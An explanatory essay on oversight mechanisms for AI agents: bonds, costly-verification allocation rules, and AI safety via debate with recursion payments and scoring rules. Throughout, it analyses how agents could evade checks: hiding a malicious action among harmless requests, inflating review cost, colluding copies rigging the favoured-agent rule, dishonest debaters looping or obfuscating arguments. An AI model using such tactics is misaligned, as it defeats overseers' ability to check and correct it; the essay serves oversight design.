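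The proposal addresses a problem that Parker and colleagues call the inspection paradox. A reader can't tell whether a message deserves attention without reading it, and can't get the attention back afterwards. The bond at least compensates the reader and discourages senders who know their messages are worthless.

Requiring AI agents to post a bond with each request would be a good defence against flooding. An attacker who hides one malicious action among 50 harmless requests, as in Turan's simulation, would forfeit 50 bonds. Deciding when an honest agent should forfeit its bond is harder. The obvious rule, keeping the bond whenever the reviewer finds no error, would take the most from A, whose errors are the rarest but also the most damaging. With a bond of 50, A would lose an average of 49.2 credits per request, D 48, C 46 and B 38.

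A better rule would return the bond whenever the request was reasonable given what the agent knew, even if the work turned out to be correct. The reviewer will already have read the work, so judging the request should not take much longer. The overseer should keep forfeited bonds, because a reviewer who kept them would profit from calling requests unreasonable.

A bond doesn't rank requests, so the overseer would still need an auction or a queue when reasonable requests outnumber slots. Like an auction, a bond also does nothing about an agent that makes no request.

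### Markets between agents and people

Most proposals for agent markets concern goods other than human attention. In *Agent Exchange*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) design a platform where teams of agents bid to sell their work on people's tasks, such as planning a business trip. The design is based on online advertising, where software runs an auction for each advertisement in under 100 milliseconds.

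Tomašev and colleagues list computing power, datasets and priority in running tasks among the things agents might bid for, but for human review they propose a tiered system. Automatic overseers would monitor the market and flag suspicious activity, a second layer of software would freeze transactions and collect evidence, and human experts would see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The overseer's software would thus choose the cases, so an agent with something to hide couldn't avoid review by declining to bid. They also suggest that high bids might need extra approval. If a person had to give it, auctioning review slots would add to the reviewers' work.

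Marketplaces where agents already hire people, such as Humwork and RentAHuman, differ from a review auction in two ways. Higher pay attracts more workers to a marketplace, while an overseer's own reviewers have a fixed number of hours in any given week. On a marketplace, the agent also chooses whom to hire. It has every reason to choose someone competent when it needs a fact or an errand, but would do better with someone lenient when it needs approval. An overseer who buys review time on such a marketplace should therefore choose the reviewer instead of letting the agent do so.

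## Checking claims without charging for checks

An overseer can also get honest reports without charging agents, as long as the overseer can check what they say and controls something they want, such as permission to take an action, computing time, or a slot for deploying work. Economists call this *costly verification*.

Suppose three coding agents, X, Y and Z, have each built a different improvement to a website, and the overseer can deploy only one. Each agent knows what its improvement is worth to the overseer and wants it deployed regardless. If the overseer deploys whichever improvement has the highest claimed value, all three agents will claim the maximum, and the overseer might as well pick at random. If the values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a random pick is worth 50 on average.

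One solution is to check the highest claim every time and award the slot only if the claim is true. The best of the three improvements is worth 75 on average, so the overseer gets 67 if a check costs 8. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives the best possible rule, which involves fewer checks.

### The favoured-agent rule

The overseer names a favoured agent and a threshold in advance. Each agent then claims a value, and the overseer subtracts the cost of checking that agent to get its net claim. If no other agent's net claim passes the threshold, the favoured agent gets the slot without a check. Otherwise, the overseer checks the agent with the highest net claim, which may be the favoured agent. That agent gets the slot if its claim is true, and another agent gets it if not.

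If X is the favoured agent in the example, the best threshold is 32, so Y or Z has to claim more than 40 to pass it.

| True values of X, Y and Z | Outcome | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 35 | X gets the slot without a check | 20 |
| 55, 30, 70 | Z gets the slot after a check | 62 |
| 90, 30, 70 | X gets the slot after a check | 82 |

In the first row, the slot goes to the worst improvement. But the overseer doesn't know that X's improvement is worth only 20, and an unchecked improvement from X is worth 50 on average.

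The threshold is t* − c, where c is the cost of checking the favoured agent and t* solves

average of t = average of max(t, t*) − c

Let t be the favoured agent's value. With values from 0 to 100, the average of max(t, t*) is 50 + t*²/200, so a cost of 8 makes t* equal to 40. If the best rival's net claim is 32, giving X the slot and checking the highest net claim both give the overseer 50 on average. If that net claim is higher, checking is better.

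| Rule | Average when a check costs 8 | Average when a check costs 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 50 | 50 |
| Always check the highest claim | 67 | 43 |
| Favoured-agent rule | 67.6 | 53.2 |

The rule helps most when checks are expensive. At a cost of 32, a rival has to claim more than 80, and the overseer checks only 36% of the time, compared with 84% at a cost of 8. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other rule without payments does better on average.

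### Why exaggeration doesn't pay

If Y's improvement is worth 30, Y gets nothing by claiming honestly. A claim of 95 would probably be the highest, but the overseer would then check it and Y would still get nothing. If neither rival's claim is above the threshold, X gets the slot whatever it says. If one is, X can win only by passing a check. Every agent therefore does at least as well by being honest as by lying, whatever the others claim.

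The reason for Y to be honest is weak, though. Y gets nothing either way, and a careless false claim would waste a check.

The same reasoning determines how often the overseer has to check. Let φ be an agent's chance of winning if it honestly makes the lowest possible claim. Suppose some higher claim wins with probability P, and the overseer checks it with probability A. A false claim then succeeds with probability P − A, so lying doesn't pay if

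A ≥ P − φ

φ is zero for Y and Z, so they can never win without a check. For X, φ is 0.16, the chance that both rivals claim less than 40. Raising φ saves checks but gives the slot to weak candidates more often.

### Work that is hard to check

When the checking cost c differs between agents, the overseer should favour the agent with the highest t* − c. This number rises with c, so an agent is more likely to be favoured if its work is harder to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this gives agents a reason to make themselves harder to check.

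In the example, Y wins 31% of the time when X is favoured and all checks cost 8. If Y raises the cost of checking its own work to 9, it becomes the favoured agent and wins 37% of the time. X and Z could do the same, and if all three costs reached 32, the overseer's average would fall from 67.6 to 53.2.

AI agents can make their work harder to check just by writing more, which is a serious problem. The overseer could limit the length of submissions, or assume a standard amount of checking effort for each type of work, so that an agent gains nothing from being obscure.

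### More slots than checks

The favoured-agent rule puts a cost on each check but, unlike a verification budget, doesn't limit how many the overseer can make. *Optimal Allocations with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2025) studies an overseer with several identical slots and fewer checks than slots. Checks within that limit have no cost.

Suppose the overseer has two slots for X, Y and Z but can make only one check. A simple rule is to check the highest claim, award that agent a slot if the claim is true, and fill the other slot by lottery. An agent that lies risks losing the good chance it would have had in the lottery by being honest. The overseer can therefore sometimes award both slots based on claims, even though one winner goes unchecked.

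The best rule for this example has two cutoffs, at about 35 and 45:

1. A claim above 45 wins a slot if it is one of the two highest.
2. A claim between 35 and 45 wins a slot only if it is the highest.
3. The overseer checks one of these winners, and an agent that lied gets nothing.
4. Any remaining slots go by lottery to the agents that have not won one.

If the claims are 90, 60 and 20, the two highest win and the overseer checks one of them. If they are 90, 40 and 20, the agent that claimed 90 wins after a check, and the other two enter a lottery for the second slot. If all three claims are below 35, a lottery assigns both slots and the overseer doesn't need the check. With more agents, the rule usually has the same form. Agents with claims above the upper cutoff compete for all the slots, and agents with claims between the cutoffs win only if their claims are among the top k, where k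 is the number of checks.

The overseer checks winners at random, but checks higher claims more often. An agent with a low value wins a slot 35% of the time if it is honest. A claim of 100 always wins, so the overseer has to check it 65% of the time. A claim of 50 wins 75% of the time, so the overseer has to check it 40% of the time. Either lie would then succeed 35% of the time, which is no better than honesty.

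| Rule | Average total value of the two slots |
|---|---|
| Lottery for both slots | 100 |
| One check on the highest claim, lottery for the other slot | 112.5 |
| Best rule with one check | 122.3 |
| Two checks, on the two highest claims | 125 |

The first check adds 22.3 and the second only 2.7, so in this example an overseer loses very little by having half as many checks as slots.

However, the optimal rule works only if the agents don't know each other's claims. Suppose Z's improvement is worth 20, and Z learns that X and Y will claim 90 and 60. An honest claim would get Z nothing, but a claim of 100 would win a slot whenever the overseer checked X instead of Z. Erlanson and Kleiner show that the optimal rule always has this weakness, while the favoured-agent rule does not. An overseer who uses the optimal rule with AI agents would have to keep the claims sealed and stop the agents from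 communicating. As in an auction, that may not be enough if the agents are copies of one model.

### Agents that arrive one at a time

Agents finish their work at different times, and the overseer may have to answer one before the next arrives. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) solves this version of the problem. As long as slots outnumber checks, the overseer can either give the next agent a slot without a check, or check the agent if its claim is above a cutoff and otherwise turn it away. Taori proves these two policies are equally good on average.

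With three agents, two slots and one check, the cutoff for the first agent is 50. Half the time its claim is higher, and the overseer gets an average of 75 from this agent and 50 from an unchecked agent later. Otherwise, both remaining agents get slots, worth an average of 100 in total. The overall average is 112.5. If the overseer instead gives the first agent a slot unchecked, that slot is worth 50 on average. Using the check on the other two agents makes the last slot worth 62.5, so the total is again 112.5.

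Checking is strictly better than not checking when there are as many checks as slots. With two checks, the average rises to 119.5, which is still less than the 122.3 the overseer gets with one check by collecting all three claims before deciding. If waiting does the agents little harm, deciding on their claims together helps more here than doubling the verification budget.

### When reviewers miss lies

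The results so far assume that a check always reveals the truth. If reviewers catch only 80% of false claims, the favoured-agent rule no longer keeps Y and Z honest. An agent with a low value gets nothing by being honest, but has a 20% chance of getting a false claim of 100 past the reviewers. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a rule close to theirs is still nearly optimal when checks are nearly perfect. If checks reveal nothing, the overseer should ignore the claims and choose the agent with the best average value. Their paper does not solve the cases in between.

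*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), an earlier paper by Erlanson and Kleiner, covers those cases for a different decision, whether to adopt a policy that some agents support and others oppose. If a check with cost c catches a lie with probability d, the overseer should treat its cost as c/d, so a check that costs 8 counts as 10 when d is 0.8.

Unreliable checks also limit how much a high claim can improve an agent's chances. A lie goes undetected with probability 1 − d even if the overseer always checks it, so the highest claim can have at most 1/(1 − d) times the lowest claim's chance of success. The ratio is 5 when d is 0.8 and 2 when d is 0.5. If agents are competing for deployment slots, weak candidates must therefore win fairly often when reviewers are unreliable. An agent's best report also comes to depend on what it expects the others to report, so the favoured-agent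 rule no longer protects against such guessing.

With two slots and one check, the best rule uses 0.96 checks on average. If reviewers caught only 80% of lies, the same rule would need 1.2 checks, because the overseer would have to check each kind of claim more often to deter lying. That exceeds the budget, so the overseer would have to assign more slots by lottery.

Late checks have a similar effect. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) assumes that the overseer checks the winner only after awarding the prize and can take back only part of its value. With many agents, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

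### Agents that misjudge their own work

In the favoured-agent model, agents know their values and have no reason to lie, so the overseer learns nothing new from the checks, which only deter false claims. But an AI agent may not know what its work is worth. *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (Khalfan, 2023) studies a single agent that has only a rough idea of its value, so a check can reveal something the agent didn't know.

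If treating claims differently is worthwhile, the best rule divides them into two groups. The overseer checks every agent with a high claim and accepts the agent only if its value turns out to be high enough. Agents with low claims get a small chance of acceptance without a check. The standard for high claims has to be strict enough to discourage weak agents from making them, so the overseer rejects some work that would have been worth accepting. Otherwise, it is better to ignore the claims and check everyone or no one, depending on the cost of checking and how well agents know their own value.

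Automatic tests can make agents' claims unnecessary. Pereyra and Silva (2023), in *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification*, assume that the overseer sees a free but imperfect score for every agent, as a university sees applicants' exam results. If the slots are identical, the best rule ignores the agents' claims and gives the slots to those with the highest scores.

Asking the agents helps when some slots are better than others. An agent that expects a high score can accept a higher bar for an ordinary slot in exchange for a lower bar for a good one. The result assumes that agents can't influence their scores, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned to pass the tests without doing good work.

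### When the overseer doesn't know the odds

The cutoffs in these examples come from a known distribution of values, which an overseer won't have for a newly released model. If the overseer estimates the distribution wrongly, the threshold under the favoured-agent rule will be too high or too low, but the agents will still have no reason to lie. Under the rule with two slots and one check, a wrong estimate can make lying worthwhile. If strong agents are more common than the overseer thought, fewer slots remain for the lottery, and a weak agent does better by claiming 100.

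*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) presents a rule that keeps agents honest whatever the distribution. Its example is a home exam where students report their own scores, but an overseer could use the same rule to match agents' computing time to their competence. Suppose competence is the share of tasks an agent would complete, and the overseer sets a floor of 0.4. Every agent that claims 0.4 or less gets 0.4 units of computing time without a check. An agent that claims a higher share t gets t units, but the overseer checks the claim with probability (t − 0.4)/t and gives the agent nothing if the check shows it lied.

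A claim of 0.8 leads to a check half the time, so a false one brings the agent 0.4 units on average, the same as the floor. If all levels of competence are equally common, the overseer checks 23% of the agents and gives each agent 0.08 units too much on average. A higher floor means fewer checks and a larger excess. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantees can reduce both at once. They also give versions of the rule for unreliable checks, though these may not be optimal. All the versions assume there is enough computing time for everyone.

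When computing time is scarce, the way the overseer divides it affects how much an agent gains by exaggerating its needs, and therefore how many checks are needed. Suppose three agents share 100 hours, and each needs either 20 or 60. The first needs 20, and the other two need 60. Dividing the hours in proportion to the claims gives the first agent 14.3 hours if it claims 20 and 33.3 if it claims 60, a gain of 19 hours. Under *constrained equal awards*, every agent gets the same number of hours, except that none gets more than it claimed. If the first agent claims 20, it gets 20 hours and the others get 40 each. If it claims 60, it gets 33.3, a gain of 13.3 hours.

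*An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) proves that, when checks are perfect and claims can take only two sizes, this division keeps agents honest with the fewest expected checks, whatever the distribution.

### Keeping to the announced rule

All these rules depend on agents believing that the overseer will follow them, but the overseer has an incentive to break them. If the agents are honest, every check under the favoured-agent rule just confirms what the agent reported. Skipping a check would save 8, but the agents would start to lie once they noticed.

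The overseer may also want to break the rule after hearing the claims. If Z honestly claims 39 and X claims 10, the overseer would rather skip the check and give Z the slot. But if agents expect this, an agent worth 5 will also claim 39.

Khalfan found that an overseer with less power to commit gives more slots to agents with low claims and does worse overall. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies which promises matter with a single agent. An overseer who can commit fully should check some claims at random. With limited commitment, the overseer's best outcome involves no random checks, so each kind of claim is either always checked or never checked.

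Software makes some of these promises easier to keep. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a program that checks AI agents' explanations. The program starts a check with a fixed probability, then tests a limited number of randomly chosen claims. If a check starts when the budget for claims is zero, the program rejects the action. An overseer could use similar software to decide which claims go to a human, and publish its records so that others could confirm it followed the rule. But the software can't ensure that the reviewer reads the work properly.

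### Agents with something to hide

No one appears to have tested these rules on language-model agents competing for a prize. The biggest obstacle may be that Erlanson and Kleiner, and also Taori, assume that giving an agent a slot never does harm, while an AI agent might use its slot to do harm.

A harmful agent that wants a slot can make a low claim. With two slots and one check, it would get one 35% of the time, always without a check. Under the favoured-agent rule, it would want to be the favoured agent. If Y and Z were copies of X that shared its aims, they could both claim zero, and X would always win unchecked.

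In one version of Ben-Porath and colleagues' rule, the overseer can leave the slot empty, which closes this gap. If an empty slot is worth 40 and a check reduces the value of filling the slot by 8, an agent has to claim more than 48 to be considered, and no one wins without a check. This version is optimal whenever an empty slot is worth more than an unchecked agent is on average. Refusal should therefore be the default for permissions that could lead to serious damage, even though the overseer will need a check for every permission it grants.

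## Paying to continue a debate

The rules in the previous section all depend on a check that can settle a claim. Some claims are too large for that, although a person could check any single step behind them. *AI safety via debate* proposes using a debate to lead the person to the step that matters. Two models, usually copies of one another, give competing answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge decides which did better. Geoffrey Irving, who developed the idea with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, described it to Quanta Magazine as a variant of breaking complex questions into smaller ones that are easier to answer honestly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of two models that each propose a travel destination. If one points out that the traveller's passport wouldn't be ready in time for the other's trip, the judge can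 check that instead of comparing everything about the two trips.

### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

*Recursion* means making one disputed sub-claim the subject of the next round. An example comes from the comments on Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), where the task is to add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers and a dishonest debater gives a false total. The debater has to support the total with a sum for each half of the list, and if the two sums add up to the false total, at least one of them is wrong. The honest debater picks a half with a wrong sum, and the dishonest one has to divide it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. Without the debate, the judge would need 1,023 additions. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round to the debate.

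*Writeup* (2020), a progress report on debate experiments, describes early debates in ordinary language in which dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their argument. The researchers therefore tried formats in which the debaters choose one claim for the next round, and the judge's opinion of the final round decides the whole debate. Christiano explained one version in the discussion under Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020). If the debaters are discussing X and disagree about Y, they start a debate about Y with one fewer round, and the judge ignores the disagreement about X. Whoever chooses Y therefore decides what the overseer checks.

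A debater could exploit this format by making claims that are each true but misleading together. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) address this by adding a question to every round about which side's overall answer is better, given the answers so far. The honest debater can choose that question for the next round and use it to explain why the other side's claims are misleading. Barnes and Christiano also save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what an ambiguous phrase meant. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate turned to next, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient.

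### Looping

If the debaters propose different claims for the next round, someone has to choose between them. Barnes and Christiano found that if the choice is random, a dishonest debater can keep asking the same question and return the debate to it whenever its own proposal is chosen. The debate can then go on indefinitely without reaching a claim that the judge understands.

Suppose the honest debater needs three rounds to reach a claim the judge can confirm, and every dishonest choice sends the debate back to the start. It then has to win the random draw three times in a row, which takes 14 rounds on average. If the debater needs ten rounds, as with the list of 1,024 numbers, the average is 2,046 rounds.

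A loop can also be a circular argument. In an example from the comments on *AI safety via market making*, a model supports "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and supports the second equation by citing the first. Each step is valid algebra. If the equations were much longer, a judge might be able to check the rearrangement but not the equations themselves.

Circles can arise without dishonesty. In another example from the same discussion, a person working out 100 + 100 asks a helper for 2 × 100. The helper asks a second helper for 100 + 100, and the second helper, who has nobody left to ask, says 150. More helpers of the same kind would not improve the answer.

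### The recursion payment

Barnes and Christiano's solution is a *recursion payment*, a small amount of score that a debater gives up for the right to choose the next sub-claim. After each round, each debater declares whether it would give up that score.

1. If neither is willing, the debate ends.
2. If one is willing, it chooses the next sub-claim.
3. If both are willing, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

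Suppose the winner of the debate gets a prize of 1, and each choice costs 0.05.

| Argument | Total payments | Result for the debater that pays |
|---|---|---|
| True, three rounds deep | 0.15 | Wins the prize and keeps 0.85 |
| Circular | 0.05 in every round | Never reaches a claim the judge can confirm, and has paid 1.00 after 20 rounds |
| True, 30 rounds deep | 1.50 | Would lose 0.50 even by winning, so it doesn't start |

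The table assumes that only one debater is willing to pay. If a dishonest debater also pays to loop, the three-round argument again takes 14 rounds on average, and each debater pays for seven of them. The honest debater wins and keeps an average of 0.65, while the dishonest one loses 0.35. The dishonest debater would have lost nothing by letting the honest one proceed, so it has a reason not to loop if it cares about its score.

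The payment depends on the depth of an argument, not its total size. Settling a dispute about a list of 1,024 numbers costs 0.50, and settling one about a list of roughly half a million costs 0.95. These figures assume that the honest debater knows which half of the list is wrong. In some arguments neither side can find the flaw, so the honest debater doesn't know what to pay for.

Losing the 30-round argument is more serious, because it is true and the judge never hears it. Sometimes the debater can rearrange it to need fewer rounds. If the argument is a calculation with 30 steps, the debater can state the result after step 15, and the two sides can then argue about either the first half or the second. Repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single step within five rounds, at a cost of 0.25. This works only if the judge can understand the halfway result, which is more likely for a calculation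 than for a legal argument.

The overseer could also lower the price. At 0.02 per round, the 30-round argument costs 0.60 and is worth making, but 20 rounds of looping cost only 0.40 instead of 1.00. To set the price well, the overseer needs some idea of how many rounds the true arguments are likely to take.

The payment is more like the fixed price for a question than an auction bid. A debater with a strong argument can't outbid a dishonest one that is trying to loop, so when both offer to pay, the dishonest debater still makes half the choices.

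### Circular arguments and stalemates

The discussion under *AI safety via market making* is the most detailed public exchange about whether payments defeat circular arguments. Unlike debate, Hubinger's proposal has one model predict what a person will conclude about a question and a second model look for arguments that would change the prediction as much as possible. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. In the comments, Hubinger suggested letting the arguments cite the first model's predictions about simpler questions. A commenter objected that nothing forces the cited questions to be simpler, so predictions could support each other in a circle.

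The commenters then discussed whether debate has the same weakness. One leaned towards thinking it does not, because the judge sees the whole line of argument and the opponent can point out circular reasoning. That doesn't help if the circle is longer than the debate. Another commenter proposed recursion payments, under which a debater loses if it keeps paying for claims that don't resolve before the round limit.

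The first objection was that the payment might hurt the honest debater, who would have to pay at every step of a circular argument to show that it is circular. The reply was that the judge should not trust a claim unless both debaters agree on it. The honest debater can therefore dispute the circular claim, give a different answer and refuse to pay. If the dishonest debater also refuses, the judge sees two conflicting answers and trusts neither. If the dishonest debater pays, it has to keep paying without reaching a claim the judge can confirm. When the dishonest debater instead disputes a true claim that has a good argument behind it, the honest debater pays until it reaches a claim that wins.

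Under this rule, the debater who wants the judge to believe a claim must pay to demonstrate it. In the three-round example, the honest debater spends 0.15 to establish its own answer and nothing to block a circular one.

The next objection was that a debate in which neither side pays seems to end in a stalemate, but the judge still has to decide. The reply was that the judge ignores claims with only circular support, and that an honest debater with a good argument will pay to present it. The same reasoning covers arguments that never end because each claim rests on a new one. An answer with only endless support loses to one with a finite argument and draws with one that has no support.

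This reply protects the judge from believing a false claim, but it doesn't ensure that the judge learns the true one. If the true answer needs 30 rounds and the false one has only circular support, neither debater pays, and the debate ends in a draw. The overseer then has to treat the question as unanswered.

The score for an unresolved debate also affects whether looping is worthwhile. Suppose the debaters split the prize if a debate reaches a limit of ten rounds. A dishonest debater that loops whenever it can will stop a three-round argument from finishing in 49% of debates. Receiving half the prize in those debates earns it about 0.25 per debate on average, while its payments average at most 0.20, so looping is profitable. A price of 0.10 per round would make looping unprofitable. But winning is worth only 0.50 more than a draw, so an honest debater would no longer gain by paying for an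 argument of five rounds or more.

Counting an unresolved debate as a loss for both sides would remove the incentive to loop, but it could also discourage honest debaters from raising real flaws. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020) quotes Vojtech Kovarik on this problem. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but not if it makes both sides lose.

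Christiano's answer to circular arguments relies on the judge instead of on payments. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Demski worried that debaters who know the limit on rounds can make indefensible statements at the end, when nobody has time to reply, and preferred to end debates at random. Christiano replied there that a judge with no rounds left should accept a statement only if it is self-evident. A circular argument never reaches such a statement, so the judge is very uncertain about the last claim and every claim that depends on it. This would make circular arguments unattractive even if continuing were free, provided that judges stay uncertain when a confident debater runs out of time.

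### Why the payment needs scores

A payment has no effect on a debater that cares only about winning. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0 regardless of what the debaters paid, a debater should pay for another round as long as it has any chance of winning. Recursion payments therefore work only if training rewards debaters for their final score.

Barnes and Christiano had another reason to replace wins with scores. Training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. Suppose two debaters disagree about how likely a machine part is to last a year. The honest debater gives the correct probability, 98%, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The part lasts in 98% of cases, and in those cases the dishonest answer looks slightly better and wins.

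A *proper scoring rule* fixes this by giving a debater its highest average score when it states the probability it believes. Barnes and Christiano use a rule that measures how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other. In its usual form, the first debater's lead is

lead = ln(first debater's probability for what happened / second debater's probability for it)

If the part lasts, the dishonest debater leads by ln(0.9999/0.98) = 0.02. If it fails, the dishonest debater falls behind by ln(0.02/0.0001) = 5.3, because it gave failure a probability of only 0.01% while the honest debater gave it 2%. On average, exaggerating loses 0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.086.

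The scoring rule also determines which errors are worth exposing. If the honest debater would gain 0.086 on average by continuing, it should pay for one round at 0.05 but not for two. Under the squared-error rule that Che and colleagues used for confidence reports, the same exaggeration would lose only 0.0004 on average, so nobody would pay 0.05 to expose it, even though the dishonest debater has understated the risk of failure by a factor of 200. The overseer must therefore choose the price and the scoring rule together.

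Probabilities cause a further problem when claims depend on each other. Suppose a dishonest argument needs both A and B to be true, and the honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. If it gives each a probability of 50%, the judge might multiply the two and conclude that the argument has a 25% chance of being sound, when the correct figure is zero. To solve this, Barnes and Christiano have both debaters answer each question assuming that the asker's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater then gives A 50%, and gives B 0% if A is true.

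Vanessa Kosoy suggested a simpler scoring method, also in *How should AI debate be judged?*. The judge states a probability p1 that the first answer is correct and a probability p2 that the second is. The first debater scores p1 − p2, and the second scores p2 − p1. If the judge says 0.7 and 0.2, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. With recursion payments, a debater would pay 0.05 for another round if it expected the round to raise its score by more than 0.05. But these scores depend on what the judge believes, not on what is true, so a debater gains as much from a misleading argument as from a sound one that convinces the judge equally well. Demski raised a different concern, that two debaters who give the same answer both score zero and learn nothing from the debate.

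### Charging for refuted arguments

Demski's own proposal in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* penalizes a debater when its opponent refutes it, rather than for continuing the debate. The debaters take turns, and the debate ends at random or when neither has more to say. After each turn, the human judges whether the new argument would defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. A debater gets 1 point for an apparent refutation, and its opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing earns no points.

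In Demski's example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first model recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the second model gets 1 point and the first loses 2. The first model then replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge now sides with the first model, and the second concedes. Both finish with −1, so the second model would have done better to concede at the start.

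The larger penalty is meant to make a debater concede when it has run out of honest arguments. Let q be the chance that the debate ends before the opponent can reply, and suppose the opponent refutes every false argument it can reply to. With a penalty of 1, a false refutation earns 1 − (1 − q) = q on average. This is never negative, so a debater can always lie without an expected loss. With a penalty of 2, a false refutation earns 1 − 2 × (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. If q is 0.1, the larger penalty changes an average gain of 0.1 to an average loss of 0.8.

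Demski also argued that this scoring lets both debaters be honest. In a free-answer debate where one side must win and the other lose, the second debater often has to find a plausible lie, because the first has already given the best answer. The overseer then can't add a penalty for lying without also punishing the second debater for doing what the debate requires.

Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the larger penalty can discourage honest debaters too. Suppose the first debater lies, and an honest refutation has a 60% chance of meeting a false but convincing reply. With a penalty of 2, the refutation earns 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the honest debater concedes and the lie stands. With a penalty of 1, it earns 0.4 on average, so the honest debater speaks up. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. The proposal works only if the chance of a convincing false reply is below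 50% in every case.

Shah defended the usual zero-sum scoring, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. If false refutations run out before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word and wins, so neither side gains by lying. If every argument, true or false, has a refutation that convinces the judge, the debaters can't distinguish honesty from dishonesty by its results, and no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts will reliably favour honesty. Demski later conceded in a note added to the proposal that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. The remaining hope was that models would find honest refutations more easily than false ones during training.

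Demski's scheme has another disadvantage for an overseer who is short of reviewers, because a person has to judge every turn, while recursion needs a verdict only on the final claim. But its penalty of 2 is a stronger deterrent than a recursion payment. A false refutation earns 1 if it survives and loses 1 overall if it fails, so the penalty discourages any that has less than an even chance of surviving. Under recursion, with a prize of 1 and a price of 0.05, a dishonest debater should pay for another round if that raises its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points.

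Recursion payments are not zero-sum either, unless the opponent receives them. Kovarik's broader concern was that debaters with a shared interest may stop pointing out each other's flaws. If the payments disappear, the two sides end a three-round debate with a combined 0.85, whereas they would keep the full 1 by stopping at once and splitting the prize. Copies of one model that cared about their combined score would therefore never pay. Giving the payments to the opponent would keep the total at 1, but a dishonest debater would then earn 0.15 by making a false claim that takes three rounds to expose. Letting the payments disappear seems better, as long as training rewards each debater only for its own score.

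### Tests with people and models

Barnes and Christiano developed their rules using debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. They do not measure how much the payments reduced looping. Judges recruited through the online platform Positly often gave poor verdicts, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement was meant to keep the debates about something the judges found hard.

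Other researchers have since tested debate with models, and *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, refers to a fair amount of this work. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, two AI systems argued opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people often already have strong beliefs. Barnes and Christiano report no test of recursion payments with models, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one.

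The experiments on charging models for questions suggest that stating a price in the instructions would not be enough to stop debaters from paying for loops. The models that You and colleagues tested kept asking an expert even when the charge was more than the answer could earn, and untrained debaters might do the same. Training could produce the opposite problem. One of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's models learned to stop asking second questions that were well worth their price, and a debater might likewise learn never to pay to continue. It could still object to false claims, since disputing a claim is free, but more debates would probably end in stalemate, and the overseer would have to check the disputed claims some other way.

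## Debates in which payment does not find the error

A recursion payment is worth making only if the debater knows which sub-claim is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both sides know contains an error but neither can locate it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Standard tests quickly show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows how to find those in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges without ever knowing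 where the factors are.

### What the payment does

Suppose the argument has 100 ranges and only one contains a factor. An honest debater that picks a range at random finds the error 1% of the time. With a prize of 1 and a price of 0.05, it would lose 0.04 on average by paying for that choice, so it should decline.

The dishonest debater has an incentive to pay. If it picks a range at random, the judge finds no factor there 99% of the time and declares it the winner, so it gains 0.94 on average. The payment rule therefore lets the dishonest debater choose what the judge checks.

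At a price below 0.01, the honest debater would find it worthwhile to pay but would still lose 99 debates out of 100. The overseer would have to check 95 of the 100 ranges to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

The judge can't reject every long argument that one debater calls flawed, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a true argument. If each argument has 100 steps, all of them pass a check in a true argument and 99 pass in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime-number example would fool a judge, since the honest debater might be able to explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They worry more about arguments where the difference is hard to explain.

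### Obfuscation in the physics debates

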